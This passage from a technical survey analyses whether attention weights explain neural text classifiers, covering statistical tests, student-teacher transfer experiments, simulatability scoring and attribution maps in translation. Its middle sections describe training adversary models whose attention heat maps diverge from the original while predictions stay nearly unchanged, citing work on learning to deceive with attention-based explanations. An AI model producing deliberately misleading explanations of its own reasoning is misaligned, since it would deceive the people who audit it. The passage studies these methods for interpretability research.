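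*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general for this reason, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance "free". Both papers are about language model benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same for small classifiers.

The standard paired test for two classifiers, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), is McNemar's test. It uses only the items that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. Let $b$ be the number of sentences that only the student with the LSTM's weights got right, and $c$ the number that only the self-learned student got right. The test statistic is

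$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. On SST, $b - c$ is about 12, so the improvement would be significant only if $b + c$ were below 38, about 2% of the test set. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report these counts, but two students with different attention weights could easily differ on more sentences than that.

The IMDB result passes the same test. The improvement was about 74 reviews out of 4,356. Even in the worst case, where the two students never misclassified the same review, $b + c$ would be about 900 and $\chi^2$ about 6.

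The two medical datasets are less balanced, so F1 cannot be used as an approximation of accuracy. Diabetes has so few positive cases that each score has a standard error of about 0.02, according to a rough calculation that assumes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. If the scores are treated as unpaired, the improvement over self-learned weights is about two standard errors on Diabetes and a little over one on Anemia. The improvements over uniform weights on Diabetes, Anemia and IMDB are all more than five standard errors.

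Scores also vary between training runs. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, used Jain and Wallace's code to train similar classifiers with ten random seeds each. The standard deviation of the LSTM's accuracy was 1.11 percentage points on SST, 1.34 on IMDB, 0.49 on Anemia and 1.44 on Diabetes. If the students varied as much as the LSTM on IMDB, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gap between the LSTM's weights and the self-learned ones. A word-by-word model may well vary less than an LSTM, but measuring that would take several runs.

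The choice of teacher adds more variation. Madhyastha and Jain found that, on average, 40% to 60% of the most important words changed from one random seed to another, so a teacher trained with a different seed could have guided the classifier rather differently.

The LSTM's weights beat the self-learned ones on all four datasets, which counts in their favour because it would happen only one time in 16 if they were no better. Overall, the LSTM's weights clearly help the word-by-word classifier more than equal weights do, except perhaps on SST, and they probably help it more than the weights it can learn for itself. More training runs would settle the second comparison without much computing time. Ten runs with each of the two sets of weights on each of the four datasets would total 80, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's whole study took roughly 250 runs of 10 to 120 minutes, nearly all on a single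 graphics card.

### Why a student without context benefits

The teacher learned its attention weights for hidden states that mix many words, so it is not obvious why they should help a model that has only the words. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, based on the order in which a network learns. At the start of training the attention weights are nearly uniform, and the classifier first learns which words go with which label from how often each word occurs with each label. Once the hidden state at "dull" pushes the output towards negative, moving attention to "dull" in negative reviews reduces the loss, so the attention layer learns to do that.

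To analyse the early stage, Snell and colleagues replaced the hidden states with plain word vectors and averaged them with equal weights. The result is almost the same model as the uniform student, without the tanh layer. With two classes, a word's score at first changes in proportion to

$$C_{w,\text{pos}} - C_{w,\text{neg}}$$

where $C_{w,\text{pos}}$ counts the occurrences of word $w$ in positive texts, each divided by the length of its text, and $C_{w,\text{neg}}$ does the same for negative texts. On this account, the teacher starts its training much as the uniform student does.

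They tested the account by training a BiLSTM with uniform attention weights and computing, for each position in a text, how probable the correct label would be if the network attended only there. In an ordinary classifier, the position with the largest attention weight was among the top 5% by this measure in 53% of IMDB reviews and 20% of SST sentences, compared with about 5% and 8% by chance. They also trained only the attention layer, leaving everything else at its random starting values. When they compared that attention with the ordinary classifier's in the same way, the figures were only 9% and 14%. The links between words and labels can therefore form without trained attention, but attention learns little without those links.

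An experiment on copying text supports the same conclusion. Snell and colleagues first trained the network on inputs that all contained the same 40 words in different orders. Each input word occurred equally often with each output word, so co-occurrence carried no information, and the network sometimes failed to learn to copy at all. When they instead drew the 40 words for each input from a set of 60, the network learned to copy every time.

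Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a version of this for a model much like the self-learned student, which applies attention directly to word vectors. After one training step from a random start, the vector $E_w$ of each word has moved along the output direction $v$:

$$E_w^{\text{new}} \approx E_w + \frac{\eta}{2}\, c_w\, v, \qquad c_w = \frac{N_w^{+} - N_w^{-}}{N}$$

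Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N_w^{+}$ and $N_w^{-}$ are the numbers of times the word occurs in positive and negative texts, and $N$ is the total number of words in the data. Wu and colleagues then held the word vectors fixed and trained only the attention. They proved that the attention selects every decisive word if its direction converges. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one word that appears with only one label, and that all its other words are equally common with both labels.

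Real reviews break that assumption, but in experiments on IMDB and Yelp reviews where all parts of the model trained together, words more strongly associated with one label still received more attention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only word frequencies, not how words affect one another.

Other theoretical work has found a similar order of learning. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that the output weights of a one-layer model already match part of the signal after a single training step, before its attention has developed. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, studied networks that start training with very small weights, including a language model. The networks' word vectors first reflected how each word relates to the label on its own, and only later how it does so in combination with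 other words.

If Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM learned in this order, its large weights would tend to fall on words that co-occur strongly with one label. The student learns its word scores from the same texts, so it gives strong scores to many of the same words, and the guide increases their influence. This would explain the improvement over uniform weights. It also fits the larger improvement on IMDB than on SST, though SST's shorter sentences could also explain that.

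The account depends on evidence staying near the word it came from, which doesn't always happen. Snell and colleagues trained a classifier with uniform weights to detect one keyword in a sequence of 40. Early in training the evidence was strongest at the keyword, but after long training it was strongest at the last position, wherever the keyword was. A teacher that attended to that last position would be a poor guide for a word-by-word student.

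Co-occurrence also doesn't explain why the LSTM's weights did better than the student's own, because the student could find the same words by itself. What it cannot do is change its mind about a word. Its attention layer scores each word separately, so the ratio between two words' weights is always

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{\,e_i - e_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the attention scores of the two words. If "funny" gets twice the weight of "predictable" in one review, it does so in every review that contains both. The LSTM can lower the weight of "funny" after "never". Its advantage as a guide could come from such adjustments, or simply from a better general sense of which words matter. An experimenter could separate the two by giving each word the average weight that the LSTM assigns to it across the training texts, rescaled to sum to one in each text. If the student did just as well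 with this guide, it would not need the LSTM's adjustments for context.

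## Using adversarial attention as a control

The word-by-word student did better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform or self-learned ones, but neither alternative came from a model that makes the same predictions as the LSTM. If a second LSTM made nearly the same predictions while attending to other words, and its weights guided the student just as well, the student's score would be no reason to prefer the first LSTM's weights to the second's. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore added a rival set of weights as a control, reasoning that a true alternative should guide the student equally well.

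As a control, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second classifier, the adversary, to attend to different words from the first across a whole dataset. The weights that Jain and Wallace found separately for each text were unsuitable because no model had produced them.

### Training the adversary

The adversary has the same architecture as the teacher. For each training text, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b]$$

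where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the teacher. The correct labels do not appear. For two classes, the first term is simply the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. The second term lowers the loss as the adversary's attention moves away from the teacher's. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary only imitates the teacher's predictions, and a larger $\lambda$ allows larger errors in exchange for more distant attention.

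For example, suppose the teacher gives some word a weight of 0.0001. If the adversary moves all its attention there, the KL term is $\ln(1/0.0001)$, or 9.2. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this lowers the loss by about 0.009, which a change of 0.009 in the predicted probability would cancel.

The KL term has no upper limit, and it is largest when all the attention falls on the word with the teacher's smallest weight. If that weight is 0.0001, the term is about 9.2, whereas spreading the attention evenly over ten words with that weight gives 6.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used to report their results, would be about 0.69 in both cases. The loss therefore favours attention concentrated on a single word that the teacher ignored. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used the same KL term and found that all the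 attention went to one uninformative word in most of their examples.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tried 10 to 16 values of $\lambda$ on each dataset. The table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention diverged from the teacher's by more than 0.4 on average.

| Dataset | λ | Teacher's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Prediction distance (TVD) | Attention divergence (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
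| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The divergences give an upper limit on shared weight, which is the sum over all positions of the smaller of the two attention weights. Shared weight is at most $1 - \text{JSD}/\ln 2$, so on IMDB the two models shared at most 42% of their attention on average. The adversary still scored an F1 of 0.906. Its small lead over the teacher means little, since Wiegreffe and Pinter picked these models by their test scores.

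### Reading the trade-off curve

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted prediction distance against attention divergence as $\lambda$ increases. On IMDB, the prediction distance was 0.011 at a divergence of 0.043, 0.014 at 0.405, 0.022 at 0.615 and 0.038 at 0.691. The curve is flat at first and steep at the end, so attention can change a lot before the predictions change much, which supports Jain and Wallace. If the curve rose steeply from the start, even small changes in attention would noticeably change the predictions, which would count in favour of attention as an explanation.

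Most of the curves had the first shape, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They objected to the size of the effect in the earlier work, because the text-by-text search results lay well below their curves. In one IMDB review, which contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the text-by-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. The predicted probability of a positive review was above 0.998 in both cases.

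On SST the prediction distance was already 0.032 at $\lambda = 0$, so nearly all of the 0.036 in the table comes from imperfect imitation rather than from moving the attention. Even at $\lambda = 1$, with a divergence of 0.624, the distance was only 0.039. The LSTM with uniform weights also lay below the SST curve, so fixing the weights at equal values changed the predictions less than training an adversary to a similar divergence.

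The curve for patients with diabetes rose steeply almost from the start, but these patients make up only a fifth of the test set, so the overall Diabetes curve looks much flatter. This agrees with the shuffling results, in which attention mattered mainly for positive cases.

In their later joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe interpreted even a steep curve less favourably, because the differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and attention varies a lot between random seeds anyway.

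### The adversary's weights as a guide

For the transfer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the attention of the adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ on the word-by-word student.

| Dataset | Adversary's own F1 | Divergence from teacher's attention | Student's F1 with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.592 |
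| IMDB | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.700 |

With the teacher's weights, the student had scored 0.753, 0.931, 0.824 and 0.905. The contrast is clearest on IMDB, where the adversary classified reviews as well as the teacher did, but the student scored 0.205 lower with the adversary's weights than with the teacher's. On both film datasets, the student did far worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, and calling every review positive would have scored 0.67. On Diabetes, the student did poorly with the adversary's weights but still better than with equal weights, which gave 0.404.

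The Diabetes comparison has a more serious problem. A control should keep the predictions fixed and change only the attention, but this adversary's F1 was 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the teacher and 0.706 for the LSTM with uniform weights. Its attention may have guided the student poorly partly because it also worked poorly for the adversary. The adversary with $\lambda = 0.0002$ matched the teacher's F1 and would have been a fairer control, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report how well its weights guided the student. The SST adversary also scored below its teacher, at 0.815 against 0.831, but the cause there is imperfect imitation, since the adversary with $\lambda = 0$ scored 0.816.

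On Anemia, unlike the other datasets, the adversary's weights guided the student as well as the teacher's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most patients in this dataset are positive cases, and that positive cases in such medical data tend to contain a handful of telltale words. An adversary cannot easily make its predictions without those words, so its attention stayed closer to the teacher's, with a divergence of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. This means the adversary and the teacher share at most 17% of their attention weight on Anemia and at most 11% on IMDB. The difference looks small given the large gap in the student's performance, but a student can compensate for a low weight on a telltale word by learning a more extreme score for it.

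The adversary may also have found other useful words in the long discharge summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report which words it attended to. Either way, the student's score on Anemia gives no reason to prefer the teacher's weights to the adversary's.

The failures on the film datasets may arise because the adversary attends to the wrong words, or because it attends to so few that the student has almost nothing to work with. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Attending to too few words would explain why the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights, which let the student use every word. Shuffling the teacher's weights within each text would provide a useful extra guide, since it would keep the weights as concentrated as the teacher's but make their positions random.

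The loss also pushes the adversary's attention away from the words the teacher weights most heavily. If those are the most informative words, the adversary must attend to less informative ones. Its failure as a guide then partly repeats the earlier finding that the teacher's words are informative by themselves.

### Two readings of the failed guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction, which an adversary cannot easily reproduce. They think ordinary training tunes the attention layer to give useful words more weight, and that the adversary loses this weighting even though it imitates the teacher's decisions.

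A sceptic can use the same IMDB result to argue that an LSTM can predict well whether or not its heat map highlights informative words. The adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, yet its attention weights were nearly useless to the student, which sees one word at a time. The adversary's hidden states must therefore have contained evidence from other words in the review, as the one at "film" did in the worked example.

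Meister, Lazov and colleagues make this argument explicitly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They report that moving a trained model's attention far from the original greatly reduces accuracy, while training a new model to attend elsewhere does not. If both models need the same information to be accurate, the new one has probably redistributed it among its hidden states. The first finding fits poorly with Jain and Wallace's search, which found very different attention weights that left the predictions almost unchanged, but the second is enough for the argument.

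They also measured how evenly the input words influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (a single word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). BiLSTM classifiers averaged 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST, and transformers averaged 0.76 and 0.73. So on SST, where moving the attention had almost no effect, a BiLSTM's hidden state depends on nearly the whole sentence.

Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder provide more direct evidence in *Staying True to Your Word*. They applied the output layer of an ordinary BiLSTM classifier to one hidden state at a time. In one SST sentence, most states gave nearly the same probability as the full model. Across correctly classified texts, the average probability from a single state was 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on Anemia, where 0.5 means undecided. An adversary trained on SST can therefore attend almost anywhere without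 learning much new. On IMDB the ordinary states are less decisive, so an adversary probably has to learn to carry the evidence to the words it attends to.

Tutek and Šnajder also trained classifiers with an added masked-word prediction task, which encourages each hidden state to retain its own word. Adversaries of these classifiers had to change the predictions more for the same shift in attention, except for one outlier on Diabetes. We would expect this under the sceptical reading, because evidence that stays near its own word is harder to recover from other words' hidden states.

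Wen and colleagues tested whether an adversary's attention still ranks hidden states by how informative they are about the output. It did so nearly as well as ordinary attention, and the rank correlation fell by no more than 0.09 on any of seven classification datasets. They took this as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. The result also suggests that when attention shifts to other positions, the informative states shift with it, so the adversary's weights can describe its hidden states well and still mislead someone who reads them as weights on words.

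The two readings are compatible. The authors' reading is that ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words, and the student's good scores with the teacher's weights support it. An LSTM can still predict well without attending to those words, as the sceptical reading holds and the IMDB adversary clearly shows. A developer with a new classifier therefore cannot infer from its accuracy that its heat map highlights informative words.

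*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several. It also removes the sentences with the highest attention from a legal case and measures how the model's predictions change. Unlike a guide score, this directly tests whether the model itself depended on those sentences.

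### Objections to the adversary's objective

Tutek and Šnajder ran the adversarial training themselves, with Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of the KL term, and found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. They object first that the adversary learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it must also copy the teacher's mistakes. A model that makes the same mistakes is likely to use similar patterns in the data and attend to similar words. The search may therefore miss accurate models with quite different attention, which would make attention look harder to manipulate than it is.

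Copying the original model's mistakes is an advantage for a control in a transfer test, because the control should keep all predictions fixed, including the wrong ones. It is more of a problem when the trade-off curve is used to judge how many good explanations a dataset allows. An adversary trained on the correct labels, with the same penalty for similar attention, would suit that question better.

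Their second objection is that, without human annotations of the relevant words, a large divergence does not show whether a heat map is misleading or a legitimate alternative, such as one that highlights a second sufficient reason in the same review. The student can help tell these apart, because a legitimate alternative should guide it well, as the adversary's weights did on Anemia. A low student score is harder to interpret, because overly concentrated attention could also cause it.

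Single training runs add further uncertainty. On SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained a divergence of 0.150 with $\lambda = 0.00052$ and 0.514 with $\lambda = 0.000525$. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the second value and got 0.316. Their largest divergence was 0.664 on AG News, with a prediction distance of only 0.009. This fits the earlier finding, from the uniform baseline, that this task hardly needs attention.

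Wen and colleagues also tried to train adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, but the resulting attention did not differ from the original. This agrees with the earlier evidence that attention matters more in tasks with two texts. They mention the failure only briefly and do not report which values of $\lambda$ they tried, so a wider search might still succeed. For now, transfer tests on these tasks lack this control.

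## Scoring the student against the teacher's own predictions

Wiegreffe and Pinter scored their students only against the correct labels. To find out whether attention weights help predict the teacher's answers, an experimenter has to compare those answers with the student's.

### Accuracy and agreement

Suppose a teacher sorts 100 reviews into positive and negative and gets 90 right, while a student gets 88 right. If the student's 12 mistakes include all 10 of the teacher's, the two differ on only two reviews and agree on 98. If they never make a mistake on the same review, they differ on 22 and agree on 78. For a two-class task, with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 1, the limits are

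$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If the two models' mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 80% of reviews ($0.90 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.12$). So 80% agreement would show only that both models are good at the task.

With more than two classes, both models can also misclassify an item but predict different classes. A student that misclassified all 10 items the teacher misclassified, but never chose the same wrong class as the teacher, would agree with it on 88 items instead of 98.

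A perfect classifier would agree with this teacher on exactly 90 reviews and share none of its mistakes. Agreement proves that the student repeats some of the teacher's errors only if it exceeds the teacher's accuracy. The excess is the minimum share of items on which both make the same mistake.

### Guides that give away the answer

Wiegreffe and Pinter's student received the teacher's attention weights for the test reviews too, and those weights could reveal the teacher's answer. For example, a teacher might put all its attention on "the" whenever it predicts positive and on "a" whenever it predicts negative. The word-by-word student would learn to score "the" high and "a" low. It would agree with the teacher on every test review that contains both words, but this agreement wouldn't explain what makes the teacher call a review positive.

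Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the same trick with highlighted words, where the first word of the text is highlighted for one answer and the second word for the other. Such explanations can get a perfect score in many tests where the student sees explanations of the test items.

Sensible explanations leak the answer too. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "dull", and the teacher attends mostly to "dull", a reader can guess its answer from the heat map alone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in natural language inference. The paper doesn't count this against the explanations. It proposes a correction that splits the test items by whether a model can infer the answer from the explanation alone.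 For each group, the experimenter measures how much the explanations improve a second model's predictions of the answer, and then averages the two gains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

The average gives both groups equal weight, however few items one of them contains. Pruthi and colleagues object that this average fails when nearly all explanations leak. Suppose the second model predicts 70% of the answers without explanations and all of them with the trick highlights. The leaking group then has a gain of 0.30. If the other group contains a single item and has no gain, the corrected score is still 0.15, even though the explanations have no content. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

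### Explanations as teaching material

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the student explanations only during training. They compare this with a committee that explains its past admission decisions to future applicants. If the explanations are good, an applicant who has studied them should predict the committee's decisions on new applications more accurately, even though those decisions have no explanations yet.

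Their name for agreement is simulation accuracy. For a student $f_S$ and a teacher $f_T$, it is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The value of a set of explanations is how closely a student trained with them agrees with the teacher, minus how closely a student trained without them does. Both students learn from the teacher's answers and never receive the correct labels.

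The main experiment used film reviews from IMDB. The teacher was BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, with a classifier on top, and it was right on 93.5% of test reviews. Pruthi and colleagues split those test reviews into training, development and test sets for the students. They compared attention with six other ways of scoring words, highlighting the top 10% of words in each review so that every student received the same amount of information. The highlights varied a lot between methods. Attention's highlights shared only 15% to 30% of their words with any other method's, compared with 10% for random highlights.

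Of the three control students, one received no explanations and another received random highlights. The third received trivial explanations that encoded the teacher's answer by highlighting the first tenth of the review if the answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative.

### Two ways of learning from highlights

The first way is a form of attention distillation. Pruthi and colleagues turn the highlights into a target distribution $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$, which is uniform over the highlighted words and almost zero elsewhere, and penalise the student when its own attention differs from it. The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of the penalty. Added to a loss that training minimises, this would reward the student for moving its attention away from the highlights, whereas the text describes a term that reduces the divergence. The version that does so is

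$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big[\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0$$

For a review of 100 words with 10 highlighted, a student with uniform attention has a divergence of about $\ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30$. If it spreads 80% of its attention evenly over the highlighted words, the divergence falls to $\ln(0.1/0.08) = 0.22$. A BERT student has many heads, so the penalty applies to the average attention of the heads in the last layer. It covers only the attention from the special token at the start of the text, whose hidden state the classifier uses.

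The second way, multitask learning, needs no attention. The student learns to predict both the teacher's answer $y_i$ and the highlights $e_i$ from the text $x_i$, using mostly the same parameters for both:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

If the highlighted words are also the ones that determine the answer, learning to find them should help the student predict it.

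Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported their verdict. With 600 reviews, the attention penalty raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning made no real difference. With 1,200 reviews, accuracy was 81.1% without explanations, 84.0% with the penalty and 82.5% with multitask learning. When the researchers randomly removed more and more of the human marks, the students' accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.72 with the amount of noise), so the measure responds to at least this simple kind of damage.

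### Results with a trained teacher

The table shows percentage agreement with the BERT teacher for two of the students and some of the explanations. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Layer conductance applies a similar idea to a hidden layer. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's answers on altered copies of the review.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | Same, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 reviews | Same, 8,000 reviews |
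|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

For the BERT student, attention was the best explanation at both sizes. The student trained on 1,000 reviews with attention highlights agreed with the teacher more often than the student trained on 2,000 reviews without highlights.

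The score of 95.2% is also higher than the teacher's accuracy of 93.5%, so the student must have repeated the teacher's mistake on at least 1.7% of reviews, or about a quarter of all the teacher's mistakes. This is approximate because the students' test set was only part of the set used to measure the teacher's accuracy. The student without explanations could have scored its 92.6% without repeating any of the teacher's mistakes, although two models trained on similar reviews would almost certainly share some.

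Trivial highlights reduced agreement by 8.7 points with 1,000 training reviews. To follow them on a new review, the student would need the teacher's answer before computing its own attention. The penalty also pulls the student's attention towards the opening of the review, away from more useful words. The same highlights could have produced perfect agreement if the student had also received them with the test reviews.

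Attention might have an unfair advantage, because the penalty compares the student's attention with highlights that came from attention. Pruthi and colleagues address this with the BiLSTM student, which has no attention layer and can learn from the highlights only through the second task. With 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised its agreement with the teacher by seven points. Random highlights raised it by 4.7 points and trivial ones by 6.3, so most of the gain did not depend on which words the teacher attended to. Learning to tag words apparently helps this network almost regardless of the tags. This result is an exception to the paper's conclusion that trivial explanations do no better than none. The evidence for attention is clearer with 8,000 reviews, where attention highlights added 3.2 points and random ones added 1.3.

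The BERT student's results are better evidence against the objection. When it learned from 4,000 reviews through the second task, with no penalty on its attention, it reached 96.0% with attention highlights, 94.1% with random highlights and 93.6% with none.

Explanations help the student less as its training data grows. Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test on question answering, with explanations that link phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. The links raised the student's F1 by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but gave no gain with 16,000. A high score in this test therefore means that the explanations help a student learn the teacher's behaviour from few examples, though a student with enough examples may learn it just as well without them.

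### How stable the rankings are

An explanation method could do well with one student and badly with another, so Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of methods from different set-ups. Changing settings such as the size and learning rate of a BiLSTM student with attention hardly affected the ranking, with an average τ of 0.95. Switching the same student between the penalty and multitask learning gave a τ of 0.64. Between different students, τ was 0.65 with the penalty and 0.47 with multitask learning. The average over all combinations was 0.52, which means that about three quarters of the pairs of methods were in the same order in two set-ups.

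Pruthi and colleagues call this high agreement, but the ranking of explanations can still change with the student. The rankings from BERT-large and the BiLSTM without attention, both with multitask learning, had a τ of only 0.28. Attention came first for both BERT students under both ways of learning, but for a BiLSTM with attention, trained with the penalty on 2,000 reviews, layer conductance and integrated gradients both reached 85.5% and attention 84.6%. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student. The number of highlighted words mattered less, and attention remained the best explanation for BERT-base when they highlighted 5%, 20% or 40% of the words.

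The rankings from the student test agreed only moderately, at an average τ of 0.39, with those from two tests that change the teacher's input. One removes the highlighted words, the other keeps only those words, and both measure how the teacher's output changes. LIME came first in both, although it had hardly helped the BERT students. Its first place is unsurprising, since LIME itself works by deleting words and recording the teacher's response. Attention came second in one test and third in the other, so its good results do not depend on the student set-up alone.

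### Human students

Pruthi and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment with people. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, each studied 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlights, then predicted its answers on 20 new reviews without highlights. The researchers deliberately included enough of the teacher's errors that it was wrong on half of the reviews in the study. Someone who ignored the teacher and judged the sentiment of every review correctly would therefore have scored about 50%.

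The average scores were 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for random highlights against attention). With so few people and such varied scores, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from attention, and it does not show that random highlights are better. An earlier experiment in which people studied 16 or 32 examples was also inconclusive. So far, the advantage of attention as teaching material has been shown only for neural networks.

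Even with neural students, a good score may come from a modified form of the teacher's attention. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) trains a student with attention-based explanations, measures how well the student predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs, and adjusts how it derives the explanations from the teacher's attention so that the next student does better. On every task in the paper, students learned more from these optimised explanations than from fixed attention or gradients. This suggests that a plain average over heads discards useful information. However, the student's score is no longer an independent check on the explanations, because they were fitted to it.

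### Attribution maps in a translation model

Translation is a harder case because the model produces a whole sentence, and each word may depend on different source words. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested eight explanation methods on translation into English from German, French and Arabic. Each method produces an attribution map, a table that scores how much every source word contributed to every word of the translation. One method averages the teacher's attention weights over all layers and heads. Another, Value Zeroing, sets a word's value vector to zero and measures how much the hidden states at other positions change, so it accounts for the information that attention moves as well as the weights.

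The students were transformers with about the same architecture as the main teacher, Marian-MT, and were trained on 220,000 sentence pairs per language. Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the maps into the attention of the student's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They rescaled each map to between 0 and 1. Before the softmax, they either combined the map with the student's attention scores by adding, multiplying or averaging, or replaced the scores with the map.

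Most of the experiments used human translations as the target, but for what the paper calls its faithfulness test, the researchers trained and scored the students on the teacher's own translations. The score was BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences between two translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results for multiplication, which generally worked best. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over randomly altered inputs, was the weakest of the eight methods.

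| Source language | No map | Attention | Value Zeroing | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.6 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| French | 53.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 58.7 |
| Arabic | 59.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 66.7 |

The gains from attention are much larger than in the film-review experiment, but the students also received the maps at test time. The researchers computed each map from the teacher's finished translation of the test sentence. A map has an entry for every word of that translation, so it shows the translation's length and roughly which source word each part comes from. For the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen", a map from the translation "I have read the book" would link the third English word to the last German one. The student would then have the verb's position in the translation before producing any words.

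Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the set-up an "oracle" setting, describe the maps as a kind of memory from which the student can reconstruct the translation, and ask readers to treat the scores only as a comparison between methods. They suggest that the maps help in the encoder because the encoder makes information about later words available to the whole sentence, which also amounts to leakage.

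The way the maps enter the encoder makes it even harder to interpret the gains as a transfer of attention. The encoder's own attention table links source words to source words, whereas one side of an attribution map stands for words of the translation. Even replacing the encoder's scores entirely with the map does not impose the teacher's weights. The map's entries lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax one weight can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times another. In a sentence of 30 words, a single entry of 1 among zeros would get a weight of only 0.09, and the others 0.03 each. Yet replacing the scores with the attention map raised BLEU for German from 54.6 to 72.0. The student can evidently use small differences in the weights to great effect, which fits the idea of the map as a memory.

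Cross-attention, through which the words of the translation draw on the source, is the natural place for such a map. In the experiments with human translations, adding maps there rarely helped. When most of the maps for Arabic replaced the cross-attention scores, BLEU fell from about 41 to 14. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that once a student chooses a different word from the reference, the fixed map no longer matches the student's sentence and prevents the student from recovering.

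They also tried random maps and nearly diagonal ones, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points. These controls show that the content of the maps matters, but they cannot rule out leakage, because neither kind of map contains information about the test translations. A better control would be a map that reveals the same word order but does not come from the teacher's internals, such as a word alignment that a separate program computes from the source and the teacher's translation. The experimenters could also follow Pruthi and colleagues and use the maps only in training, as a penalty on the student's cross-attention.

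Leakage may also distort the comparison between methods, since some maps may reveal more of the translation than others. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each kind of map from the source and the translation. The better it reconstructed a method's three largest entries per word, the more that method tended to help the students, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in the experiments with human translations. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on how easily a transformer can use a map as well as on how well the map describes the teacher.

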